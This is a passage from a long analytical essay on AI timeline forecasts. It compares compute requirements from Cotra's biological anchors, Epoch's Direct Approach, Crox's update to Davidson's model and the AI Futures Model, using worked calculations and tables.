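Small changes between neighbouring anchors have little effect on the median, but someone with a firm view about the horizon could move it by three OOMs in either direction. The median is also sensitive to the probability that every anchor is too low. Cotra chose 10% but thought 25% would be defensible, and that change alone raises the median by more than an OOM. She released the report in September 2020 in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its estimates were "very much in flux".

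### The premises

To accept the resulting distribution, a reader has to accept three claims:

1. The computation in brains is a guide to the computation AI needs.
2. Training requirements grow with model size and horizon length as the formula assumes.
3. The mixture gives reasonable probabilities to the true requirement, including the chance that it lies beyond all the anchors.

Cotra supports the comparison with brains by looking at animals. By her estimates, the AI models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, which she thought was not obviously wrong. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary of her report for general readers, adds that GPT-3 wrote like a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word. This is weak evidence, since it is hard to compare the abilities of a program that writes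 essays with those of a mouse. An error in the estimate of the brain's computation would also cause a larger error in the total. If the model needs ten times as much computation per second, it also has ten times as many parameters and needs about six times as many data points, so the total rises by a factor of about 60.

The claim about training involves a long extrapolation. Karnofsky puts GPT-3 at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the size of a human brain, and nobody had trained a model on data points that lasted months. At this scale, raising the exponent α from 0.8 to 1 while keeping K the same would multiply the compute needed in the worked example by about 800. The formula also does not cover whether developers can obtain the data. Karnofsky notes that it may be prohibitively difficult to set up a task like scientific research so that an AI can attempt it a huge number of times.

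Cotra's argument that the mixture covers the true compute requirement doesn't depend on any particular anchor being correct. She gives about an 80% chance that the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor. Her main evidence is that AI had already matched some abilities that evolution worked on, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation. Training AlphaStar took less computation in total than she estimates evolution used in one second. But success at recognising objects doesn't show that the same methods would produce a scientist, and Cotra could see how someone might give the long-horizon amount or less only about a one in three chance of being enough.

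### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply about bounds

If advanced AI comes from a new paradigm, as Yudkowsky expected, the anchors are irrelevant, because the compute that 2020 methods would need is a poor guide to what a different method would need. *Bio Anchors*, a set of excerpts from an earlier essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a challenge to play Go at a professional level using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. If that much extra compute could not make up for the missing ideas, algorithmic progress did more than steadily reduce the compute needed for the same result.

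He also thought a new paradigm would bring the date forward. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or, if it needed until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first.

Cotra's defenders reply that the anchors set limits on the date. In the title of a post for sceptics, Karnofsky says that biological anchors are about "bounding, not pinpointing" timelines. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when someone could afford it is a soft upper bound on the date by any route. On this view, a cheaper paradigm would bring AI forward without changing the bound. Karnofsky regards the evolution anchor as very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than natural selection does.

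This answers Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date but only part of his objection to the method. The bound holds only if 2020 methods would work at some scale. If no affordable amount of compute could make up for a missing idea, AI will arrive when someone has the idea, which could be before or after Cotra's date. Karnofsky responds that Cotra's dates would be too early only if researchers could not find the missing ideas in several decades, even with growing funding and plenty of computing power. That is a reasonable bet, but it relies on a judgement about future research rather than on measurements of the brain.

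An upper bound on the compute required is a reason to expect transformative AI this century, but it cannot by itself justify the median of 2052 for which Cotra's report is famous. Cotra treated her distribution as more than a bound. According to Epoch AI's summary, she thought it gave too much probability to the near future, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays, and too little to the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Karnofsky thought the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive overall, but his best guesses were close to its results.

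### Alexander's verdict and a reply

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that the disputes about them had mattered surprisingly little, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He wrote that the model's estimates would barely change if only the medium-horizon anchor remained. In the simplified mixture above, keeping only that anchor lowers the median from 10³⁵ to 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Alexander left open whether this meant that the method had worked or that Cotra had been lucky.

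The cancellation follows from Cotra's weights. She gave 35% to the anchors below the medium horizon and 35% to the anchors and the remainder above it, so the median had to fall near the middle anchor. The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the middle anchor is right. The medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the twelve that AI had to cross, although Alexander argued that the choice of horizon matters little compared with those twelve.

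His argument about the individual horizons is also doubtful. He argued that METR's measurements rule out the short horizon, because AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and were starting to do tasks that take hours, without being AGI. But METR measured the length of tasks that finished systems can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of the data points used in training. If a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do hours of work, its short-horizon training has carried over to longer tasks, which favours the short-horizon anchor.

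Developers also had not yet reached the compute that this anchor requires. If effective compute had grown from GPT-3's level at Epoch's rate, a factor of 10.7 a year, it would have reached about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026, which is past the lifetime anchor's median but still two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median.

One published reply to Alexander disputed both the cancellation and his claim that no paradigm shift had occurred. The critic argued that the amount of computation in nematodes has no bearing on how much AI needs, and that a method that produces such an estimate gives no reason to trust its other estimates. Averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not when the estimates are unrelated to that quantity.

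The same critic pointed to test-time compute, which lets a model work for longer on each question. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. In the critic's view, test-time compute explains much of the recent progress and is the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Alexander had considered test-time compute and judged it too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Another commenter partly agreed with Alexander, because running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring people, which limits the gain compared with the many orders of magnitude from larger training runs.

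The critic is right about the averaging. Test-time compute is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because developers added it to models they had already trained at great expense, and it has not replaced large training runs.

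## Compute requirements estimated from how well models predict text

Before basing her model on brains, Cotra considered a simpler method, which was to measure how fast AI systems were becoming more capable and extend the trend. She rejected it because it was unclear what measure of capability to use. The Direct Approach uses how well a language model predicts human text. Barnett, who developed the method with Besiroglu at Epoch AI, introduced it in the 2023 post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. He wrote that it would most likely be useless for forecasting, but he suspected that the existing models were even worse.

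### Loss and scaling laws

A language model processes text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and better predictions lower it.

A scaling law is an equation that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Epoch uses a later law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models:

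L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Epoch AI prints A as 306 on the page for its interactive model, probably by mistake.)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict every word of a text, however well they know the language, since the writer could have chosen differently. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as developers add parameters and data.

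The Direct Approach relies on a standard identity from information theory. A model's loss on human text equals the entropy of that text (its inherent unpredictability) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If E is the entropy, the reducible loss is the divergence. If the divergence were zero, nobody could tell the model's writing from human writing.

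According to the scaling law, however, only infinite compute would bring the reducible loss to zero. In a 2021 forecast, Barnett had treated a loss equal to the entropy of text as roughly human-level performance, and he later realized that no finite amount of compute could reach it. He and Besiroglu therefore asked how close to zero the reducible loss must get for a model to perform at human level.

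### From loss to a length of text

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows how likely each would be to write any given next token, and updates by Bayes' rule. If the model's reducible loss is r nats per token, each token of human text moves the judge's log odds towards the right answer by r nats on average.

A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence must move the log odds by ln 9, or about 2.2. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average movement toward the right answer is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76. An ideal judge therefore needs about 1.76/r tokens, where r is the model's reducible loss per token. The formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.25 for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind built to test its scaling law, so an ideal judge would need only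 about seven tokens. This estimate applies when a human wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the calculation requires the divergence of the model's distribution from the human one, which the training loss does not measure.

Human judges are much worse than this. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs s times as many tokens as an ideal judge, and call s the slowdown factor. One way to picture it is that people notice only a fraction 1/s of the evidence, just as they would miss a single wrong pixel in a picture. The length of text a human judge needs is then

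k = 1.76 × s / r

If k is longer than the task, the judge usually can't identify the model before the task ends. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program will pass as a grandmaster in nearly every game, since most games are shorter.

Epoch's staff estimated the slowdown factor in an internal poll. The resulting distribution has a median of 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. Epoch calls the factor perhaps the most subjective input. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Researchers would then compare how much text the volunteers needed with the theoretical minimum, and check whether the ratio stays the same for different kinds of text. As a rough shortcut, Barnett suggested that anyone who thinks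 Chinchilla can reason coherently for the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50.

### A worked case

Epoch chose scientific research as the task because cheap automated research would probably speed up economic growth. Epoch's distribution for the required length puts 80% of the probability between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. The median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of an average paper, which has about 5,600.

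With a slowdown of 53, a judge needs 21,000 tokens if

r = 1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044

This is less than a fiftieth of Chinchilla's reducible loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, where C is the training compute. Choosing the best split between parameters and data for each C turns the scaling law into

r ≈ 1,070 × C^(−0.1535)

and a reducible loss of 0.0044 requires about 10³⁵ FLOP.

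The last two equations combine into C ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ × (k/s)^6.5. A text ten times as long therefore takes about three million times as much compute. Barnett and Besiroglu call the relationship between compute and k linear, which is true only on the logarithmic axes of their chart. The table changes one input of the worked case at a time.

| Change | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None (21,000 tokens, slowdown of 53) | 10³⁵ |
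| Length of one average paper, 5,600 tokens | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Slowdown of 10 | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| Ideal judge, with no slowdown | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| α and β both higher by 0.05 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| α and β both lower by 0.05 | 6 × 10⁴¹ |

Epoch's interactive model uses a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent, so the last two rows are well within the model's uncertainty. According to Barnett, the method has an advantage over biological anchors because experiments could narrow these ranges and researchers could test it on games such as chess and Go, where the compute needed is already known.

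### From a bound to a date

Epoch treats the requirement as a soft upper bound because developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating scientists. AI could also transform the economy by some route other than science.

The interactive model turns the bound into a forecast in four steps. It first draws the task length, the slowdown factor and the scaling-law constants from their distributions thousands of times, which gives a distribution for the compute requirement. A reader pointed out in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong that, in the original notebook, this distribution implied a probability of about 12% that transformative AI already existed.

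The second step adjusts the estimate for the fact that past training runs have not produced transformative AI. Epoch AI treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely in any year as training runs grow. The model then updates on its absence during eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, roughly the size of the largest run at the time. Simply ruling out every requirement below 10²⁵ FLOP would create an implausible jump in probability at that point, because a failure at 10²⁵ is also evidence against requirements slightly above it.

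Next, Epoch shifts the distribution down because it describes an upper bound. Epoch thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remain the dominant approach. To reflect that judgement, the model multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². No measurement supports the choice of 5/7. Finally, the model compares the requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms.

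The model's date of 2029 is the median of a wide distribution, with a tenth of the probability before 2025 and a tenth after 2084. The probability of arrival is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Earlier versions gave later dates. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 with the original 2023 settings. Epoch introduced the 5/7 adjustment in July of that year and raised its growth projections in October.

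The best source for the median requirement is *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), in which the research group Convergence Analysis reran Epoch's notebook and found a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP and a median date of 2054. The interactive model gave 2033 at the time, and Convergence Analysis suspected that it used different estimates of the task length and slowdown. But the ranges in Epoch's report and on the model's page describe the same two distributions, so the 5/7 adjustment and the growth projections are more likely to explain the difference. The adjustment alone would lower a median of 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³³.

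Barnett's own estimates varied too. In the original post, his central estimate was between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP, with 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper bound. In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from May 2023, he centred his distribution on about 10³² FLOP, assuming 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

### Does convincing text show the ability to do the work?

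The first premise is justified on the grounds that any lack of competence would leave some trace in the text, which a judge could use to identify the model. This is true of an ideal judge. But if the slowdown factor means that people miss part of the evidence, Epoch's median judge misses 98% of it, which could include a subtle error that ruins a proof. The slowdown factor therefore weakens the inference from convincing text to competence, while lowering the compute requirement by eleven orders of magnitude, as the table shows. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which strengthens the inference, but a judge with better tools should also have a smaller slowdown factor, which raises the requirement again.

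Commenters on LessWrong raised several objections specific to science. Researchers spend heavily on equipment because they have to test their ideas against the world, which they can't do by reading. A paper is also only the end of a long process. A physical law can fit on one line but take far more reasoning to find, so the length of a paper may understate the length of the task. Another commenter argued that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, and that a model trained to match existing papers might only learn to restate what people already know.

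Barnett replied to the last point that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, so they seemed to learn how to produce such work rather than just copy it. But poems are weak evidence about discoveries, because a poem does not have to be true. He largely agreed about experiments. He said he was trying to estimate when a model could reason reliably over long texts, and called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow. If so, the Direct Approach estimates the compute required for one component of transformative AI, and extra time for laboratories and experiments must be added to its date.

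### Extending the scaling law

The worked case extends the scaling law about eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training compute. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) tested its extrapolations at up to 20 times the compute used to fit them. In Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve*, an AI researcher was optimistic that the loss would keep falling for "a couple more orders of magnitude". The biological anchors model also involves a long extrapolation, as Barnett points out, but that doesn't make either extrapolation more reliable.

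Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* derives power laws from the way language models represent features, combine their layers and learn next-token probabilities. If these mechanisms keep operating in larger models, the curve should keep its shape. But a small error in an exponent changes the estimated compute requirement by many orders of magnitude, so a theory would have to predict the exponents very accurately to help much.

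The published constants may be wrong. In 2024, Epoch researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart, refitted the law, and found that the original equation fit the data poorly. That equation also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used about 20. With the new constants, Convergence Analysis's median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and its date moved ten years earlier, to 2044. In the worked case above, the same correction lowers the requirement from 10³⁵ to about 10³² FLOP.

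The refit also raised the irreducible loss, E, from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, about seven times the reducible loss of 0.0044 that the worked case requires. This uncertainty matters because the method assumes that E is exactly the entropy of human text. One commenter objected that E is only the limit for a particular kind of model, training method and dataset. Barnett answered that a sufficiently flexible model would converge on the true entropy, but acknowledged that real models probably would not, partly because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the true entropy were even 0.01 below E, no amount of compute would bring a model on this curve close enough to human text.

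The estimate also depends on the kind of text used. DeepMind used general internet text, and *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* notes that a scaling law applies only to the distribution of text used to fit it. Barnett replied that the exponents look very similar across kinds of data, while the other constants differ, and suggested adding about two orders of magnitude to the requirement. By the formula, that is enough if the reducible loss is twice as high as on internet text, but it does not account for a difference in the exponents. Another reader pointed out that a model could lower its average loss by learning from text unrelated to science, without getting better at science.

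Supplying enough text is another problem. At 10³⁵ FLOP, the best split between model size and data requires about 5 × 10¹⁸ training tokens, more than three million times as many as Chinchilla used. If eight billion people each wrote 1,000 tokens a day, producing that many would take more than 1,500 years. The refitted constants reduce the requirement to about 10¹⁶ tokens, which is still thousands of times what Chinchilla used. Developers could repeat text or generate it with models, but DeepMind's law does not describe training on repeated or generated text. This seems the most serious objection to the extrapolation, because it would apply even if the curve kept its shape.

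Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores without using the loss. Barnett himself doubted how much a model's loss reveals about its abilities and thought benchmark results might be needed instead. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) use a simple power law to predict accuracy on several benchmarks from the training budget alone. They also call their method a direct framework, but it is unrelated to Epoch's. Their method avoids the question of what E means, though forecasters still have to decide which score would amount to transformative AI.

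### Using a bound as an estimate

Barnett warned in the original post that the bound might be so far above the true requirement that the approach would be "fairly useless". A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected that he seemed to be using the bound as if it were an all-things-considered distribution. Barnett denied this and pointed to his own distribution, centred on 10³² FLOP, which he reached by adjusting the bound downwards. He therefore didn't make that mistake, but his central estimate comes largely from his judgement about how much less compute another route would need.

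The 5/7 rule in the interactive model has the same weakness. It also lowers high requirements more than low ones, by nearly six orders of magnitude at 10⁴⁵ FLOP but only slightly more than half an order of magnitude at 10²⁷. Epoch justifies the adjustment on the grounds that developers may find something more efficient than imitation, but this doesn't explain why the saving should be larger for higher requirements.

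Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers or completed tasks, and into running finished models for longer on each problem. Both changes make the scaling law less informative about what a given amount of compute can achieve, though neither contradicts it. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics but its writing less like a person's. A model that drafts, checks and revises a paper can also produce better work than one would predict from its next-token loss. In 2023, one of the LessWrong commenters expected faster progress in fields such as code and mathematics, where a model can easily act and learn from the result. Reinforcement learning has been most useful in these fields.

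Both developments support Epoch's decision to call the requirement an upper bound, because they are ways to get capable AI without perfect imitation. They also make the bound a worse central estimate, since the true training compute requirement is probably further below it than Epoch could have known when it chose 5/7. How much further depends partly on what a forecaster already counts as algorithmic progress. If that includes better training methods, also subtracting their effect from the requirement would count the same reduction twice.

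Reinforcement learning could also undermine the bound. If developers run out of suitable text before the loss is low enough, they will have to rely on rewards for long tasks, and the Direct Approach has no term for how much compute each attempt at a long task would take. Cotra's horizon length was meant to estimate that amount.

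## Comparing the compute requirements on one scale

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch all state their requirements in FLOP, but they assume algorithms from different years, and later algorithms need less compute. A forecaster can compare two requirements only after restating both for the same year's algorithms.

### Changing the reference year

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a requirement of R FLOP falls to R / gⁿ when restated for algorithms n years later. This is a reduction of n × log₁₀ g orders of magnitude, so it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

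| Yearly growth in efficiency | Shift, 2020 to 2022 | Shift, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (the Full Takeoff Model's original settings, according to Crox) | 0.2 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition result) | 0.5 OOMs | 1.2 OOMs |
| 2 times (one doubling a year) | 0.6 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs |
| 3 times (Epoch's later estimate) | 1.0 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| 10 times | 2.0 OOMs | 5.0 OOMs |

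Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms in his report but 2022 algorithms on the results page. If the report is right, the requirement with 2022 algorithms is 2.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP if algorithmic efficiency doubles each year and about 10³⁵ FLOP if it triples. The discrepancy is therefore between 0.6 and 1 order of magnitude, which is small compared with the distribution's range of more than ten orders of magnitude.

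Using one multiplier for all algorithmic progress is a simplification. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* adopts a definition from Epoch researchers, who measure an innovation by the increase in scale that would have improved performance equally. That increase depends on the starting scale. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, do better than older designs at today's scale but worse at small scales. The increase also depends on the performance measure, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that effective compute is undefined without one. Converting a compute requirement across two or three years is fairly safe, but the error could grow over a decade.

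### A requirement estimated from present systems

Cotra worked from brains and Epoch from the prediction of text. A third method starts with what existing AI can do and estimates how much more compute it needs to reach the milestone. John Crox used this method in 2025 to replace the requirement in Davidson's model:

1. Crox put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its size and training data.
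2. He adjusted this for threefold algorithmic progress a year since 2022, which gave about 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP with 2022 algorithms.
3. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he guessed the sizes from the prices their developers charged. This gave about 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁶, and he used 10²⁷ for the best systems of late 2024.
4. He judged that such systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value.
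5. He took the remaining distance from Davidson, who estimated 2 OOMs between 1% and 20% automation and 4 more between 20% and 100%. If each doubling of the share up to 20% takes the same number of OOMs, going from 1% to 2.5% takes 0.6 of them and leaves 5.4.

Multiplying 10²⁷ by 10^5.4 gives 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, close to Crox's figure of about 2 × 10³². His requirement is nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶ if Davidson's figure refers to 2022 algorithms, but only about three below if it refers to 2020 algorithms. The lower requirement and faster growth in effective compute moved the model's date to about 2030.

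Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible for the share that 2024 systems could automate. The same steps give:

| Share automated in 2024 | OOMs still needed | Requirement (FLOP, 2022 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 10³³ |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 2.5 × 10³² |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3 × 10³¹ |

(Crox himself gives 5 × 10³² for 1%, apparently because he started from a smaller present system in that example.) A tenfold difference in the share changes the requirement by only 1.5 OOMs, which is reassuring because the evidence for the share is thin. Crox cites METR tests in which late-2024 models matched researchers who had about four hours for a task. As a check, he notes that if AI could do 1% of the work, a researcher earning $500,000 a year should be willing to pay about $500 a month for it.

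The distance from partial to full automation matters much more. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson allowed about 1 to 8 orders of magnitude for the step from 20% to 100% automation. If 2024 systems could automate 2.5% of tasks, the low end gives a requirement of 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the high end gives 2.5 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is higher than the requirement Crox set out to replace.

Crox's argument therefore depends on which of Davidson's numbers one keeps. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and Davidson's best-guess distances, AI would need about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to automate 2.5% of tasks. If systems with 10²⁷ FLOP could already do so, either the requirement is lower or the distance is longer. Crox kept the distance and lowered the requirement. Someone who expects the last tasks to be very hard could instead keep 10³⁶ and assume a distance of nine OOMs between 2.5% and full automation, which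 is just within Davidson's range.

Crox's estimate also depends on biology more than it appears to, because Davidson based the distance partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. Crox applied a share of AI research tasks to a requirement for AGI, so his figure is too low for AGI if AI is better at research than at other cognitive work.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model also starts from present systems, but uses METR's measurements instead of a guess at the share of tasks automated. It simulates the leading AI project over time. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the project's coding, which lets the project carry out more experiments until it runs short of compute for them. Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, multiplies the value of each experiment. Together these determine research effort, which raises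 software efficiency S according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that each order-of-magnitude gain in software efficiency takes β orders of magnitude more accumulated research effort. Higher software efficiency then raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The time horizon sets only the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to an AI's success rate at different task lengths. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% in the stricter version that the AI Futures Model uses. This time horizon is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length, which describes training data.

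METR plots horizons against release dates. The AI Futures Project replaces each date with an estimate of the leading developer's effective compute at that time, because spending on chips and researchers cannot keep growing at its present rate and because AI may speed up research. It then extends the curve to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need and takes the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

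*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports using compute here. It finds that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, and its theoretical model implies that slower compute growth would slow horizon growth in proportion. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will look proportional, so the data alone cannot show that compute caused the horizon to grow.

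Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes a OOMs of effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many OOMs as the one before. Then n doublings take

a × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes a orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many OOMs as the one before, then n doublings take a(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) OOMs, or a × n if d is 1. If d is below 1, the total never exceeds a / (1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of compute. The AI Futures Project calls this superexponential growth.

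Suppose the present horizon is 4 hours and a is 0.5. Lifland's median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months, and effective compute gains about half an OOM in that time if it grows twelvefold a year. The table gives the OOMs still needed.

| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | d = 1 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| One working year | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
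| 100 working years | 7.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Infinite | Never reached | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Neither input is well known. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. The answer matters a great deal if d is 1 but hardly at all if d is 0.8. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher objects that changing d alone could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

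Lifland argues that d must be below 1 because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which corresponds to an infinite horizon. He also thinks an AI needs far fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. He gives a 90% probability to some superexponential growth.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, pointed out that METR's task lengths come from people who succeeded. An AI that completes 30% of a set of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon below an hour, even if hardly anyone else could do them. An AI could therefore surpass nearly everyone without having an infinite horizon on METR's measure. Even if Lifland is right that the curve must eventually bend upwards, his argument doesn't establish when. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and put the infinite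 horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that forecasters would face this problem until they had a trend that more people agreed on how to extend.

### The ceiling of METR's tasks

By 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR estimated how long many of them take people instead of measuring it.

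An interval this wide leaves the model's starting point uncertain by 3.6 doublings. With the illustration's inputs, reaching a horizon of one working year would take 2.5 to 4.3 more OOMs if d is 1, and 2.0 to 3.0 if d is 0.9.

The ceiling matters even more for estimating d. Over the next two OOMs of effective compute, the horizon would double four times if d is 1 and nearly five times if d is 0.9. The horizon at 0.9 would be only about 1.8 times as long as the horizon at 1, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. Unless METR or someone else builds a suite with many longer tasks, new measurements will do little to narrow the estimate of d, the parameter that matters most.

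The AI Futures Project first responded by updating its data. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to METR's revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. In August, the project said that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other ways to set the requirement.

The first uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it increases by 1.9 OOMs in that time.

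This method avoids the question of what a 100-year task is, but present uplift is also hard to measure. Anthropic employees estimated theirs at 4 on average, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 leaves 1.2 OOMs to go and an uplift of 1.04 leaves 4.0. A commenter on the update objected that AI could speed engineers up enormously and still be unable to do some part of the job, so a company could not dismiss them. The full model avoids this objection by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task.

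The second addition extends the relationship between AI capabilities and the leading AI company's revenue, using a guess at how much revenue the company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. All three methods give similar arrival dates, which the developers found somewhat encouraging. They admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate groups had produced it.

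### The requirements side by side

The next table restates the estimates in terms of 2022 algorithms, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year. If progress were twofold instead, the figures converted from 2020 would be about 0.35 OOMs higher. A dagger marks values that were calculated rather than taken directly from the modellers.

| Estimate | Milestone | Original reference year | Median (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
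|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, simplified mixture | Transformative AI | 2020 | 10³⁴ † | 10²⁸ to 10³⁹ † |
| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's report | AGI | 2020 | 10³⁵ † | 10²⁹ to 10³⁹ † |
| Full Takeoff Model, results page | AGI | 2022 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ † |
| Direct Approach, before adjustments | Text that passes for an expert's scientific work | 2022 | 10³⁵ † | 10²⁶ to 10⁴¹ † |
| Barnett's own estimate | Transformative AI | 2023 | 3 × 10³² † | 4 × 10²⁸ to 10³⁵ † |
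| Crox's update | AGI | 2022 | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁰ † to 10³⁵ |
| AI Futures Model, time horizon | Automated Coder | Present systems | 10³² † | 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ † |
| AI Futures Model, coding uplift | Automated Coder | Present systems | 10³¹ † | 10³⁰ to 10³³ † |

The ranges in the first five rows run from the 10th to the 80th percentile. The Direct Approach range reflects only uncertainty in task length and the slowdown factor. Crox's range covers his aggressive and conservative scenarios, in which he varied the present share and the distance to full automation.

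The last two rows are the roughest. Each is an estimate of present effective compute, raised by the number of OOMs from the illustrations above and rounded to the nearest OOM. The estimate of present effective compute is Crox's 10²⁷ for late 2024, increased twelvefold a year until mid-2026. The time-horizon median assumes a required horizon of one working year and a d of 0.9.

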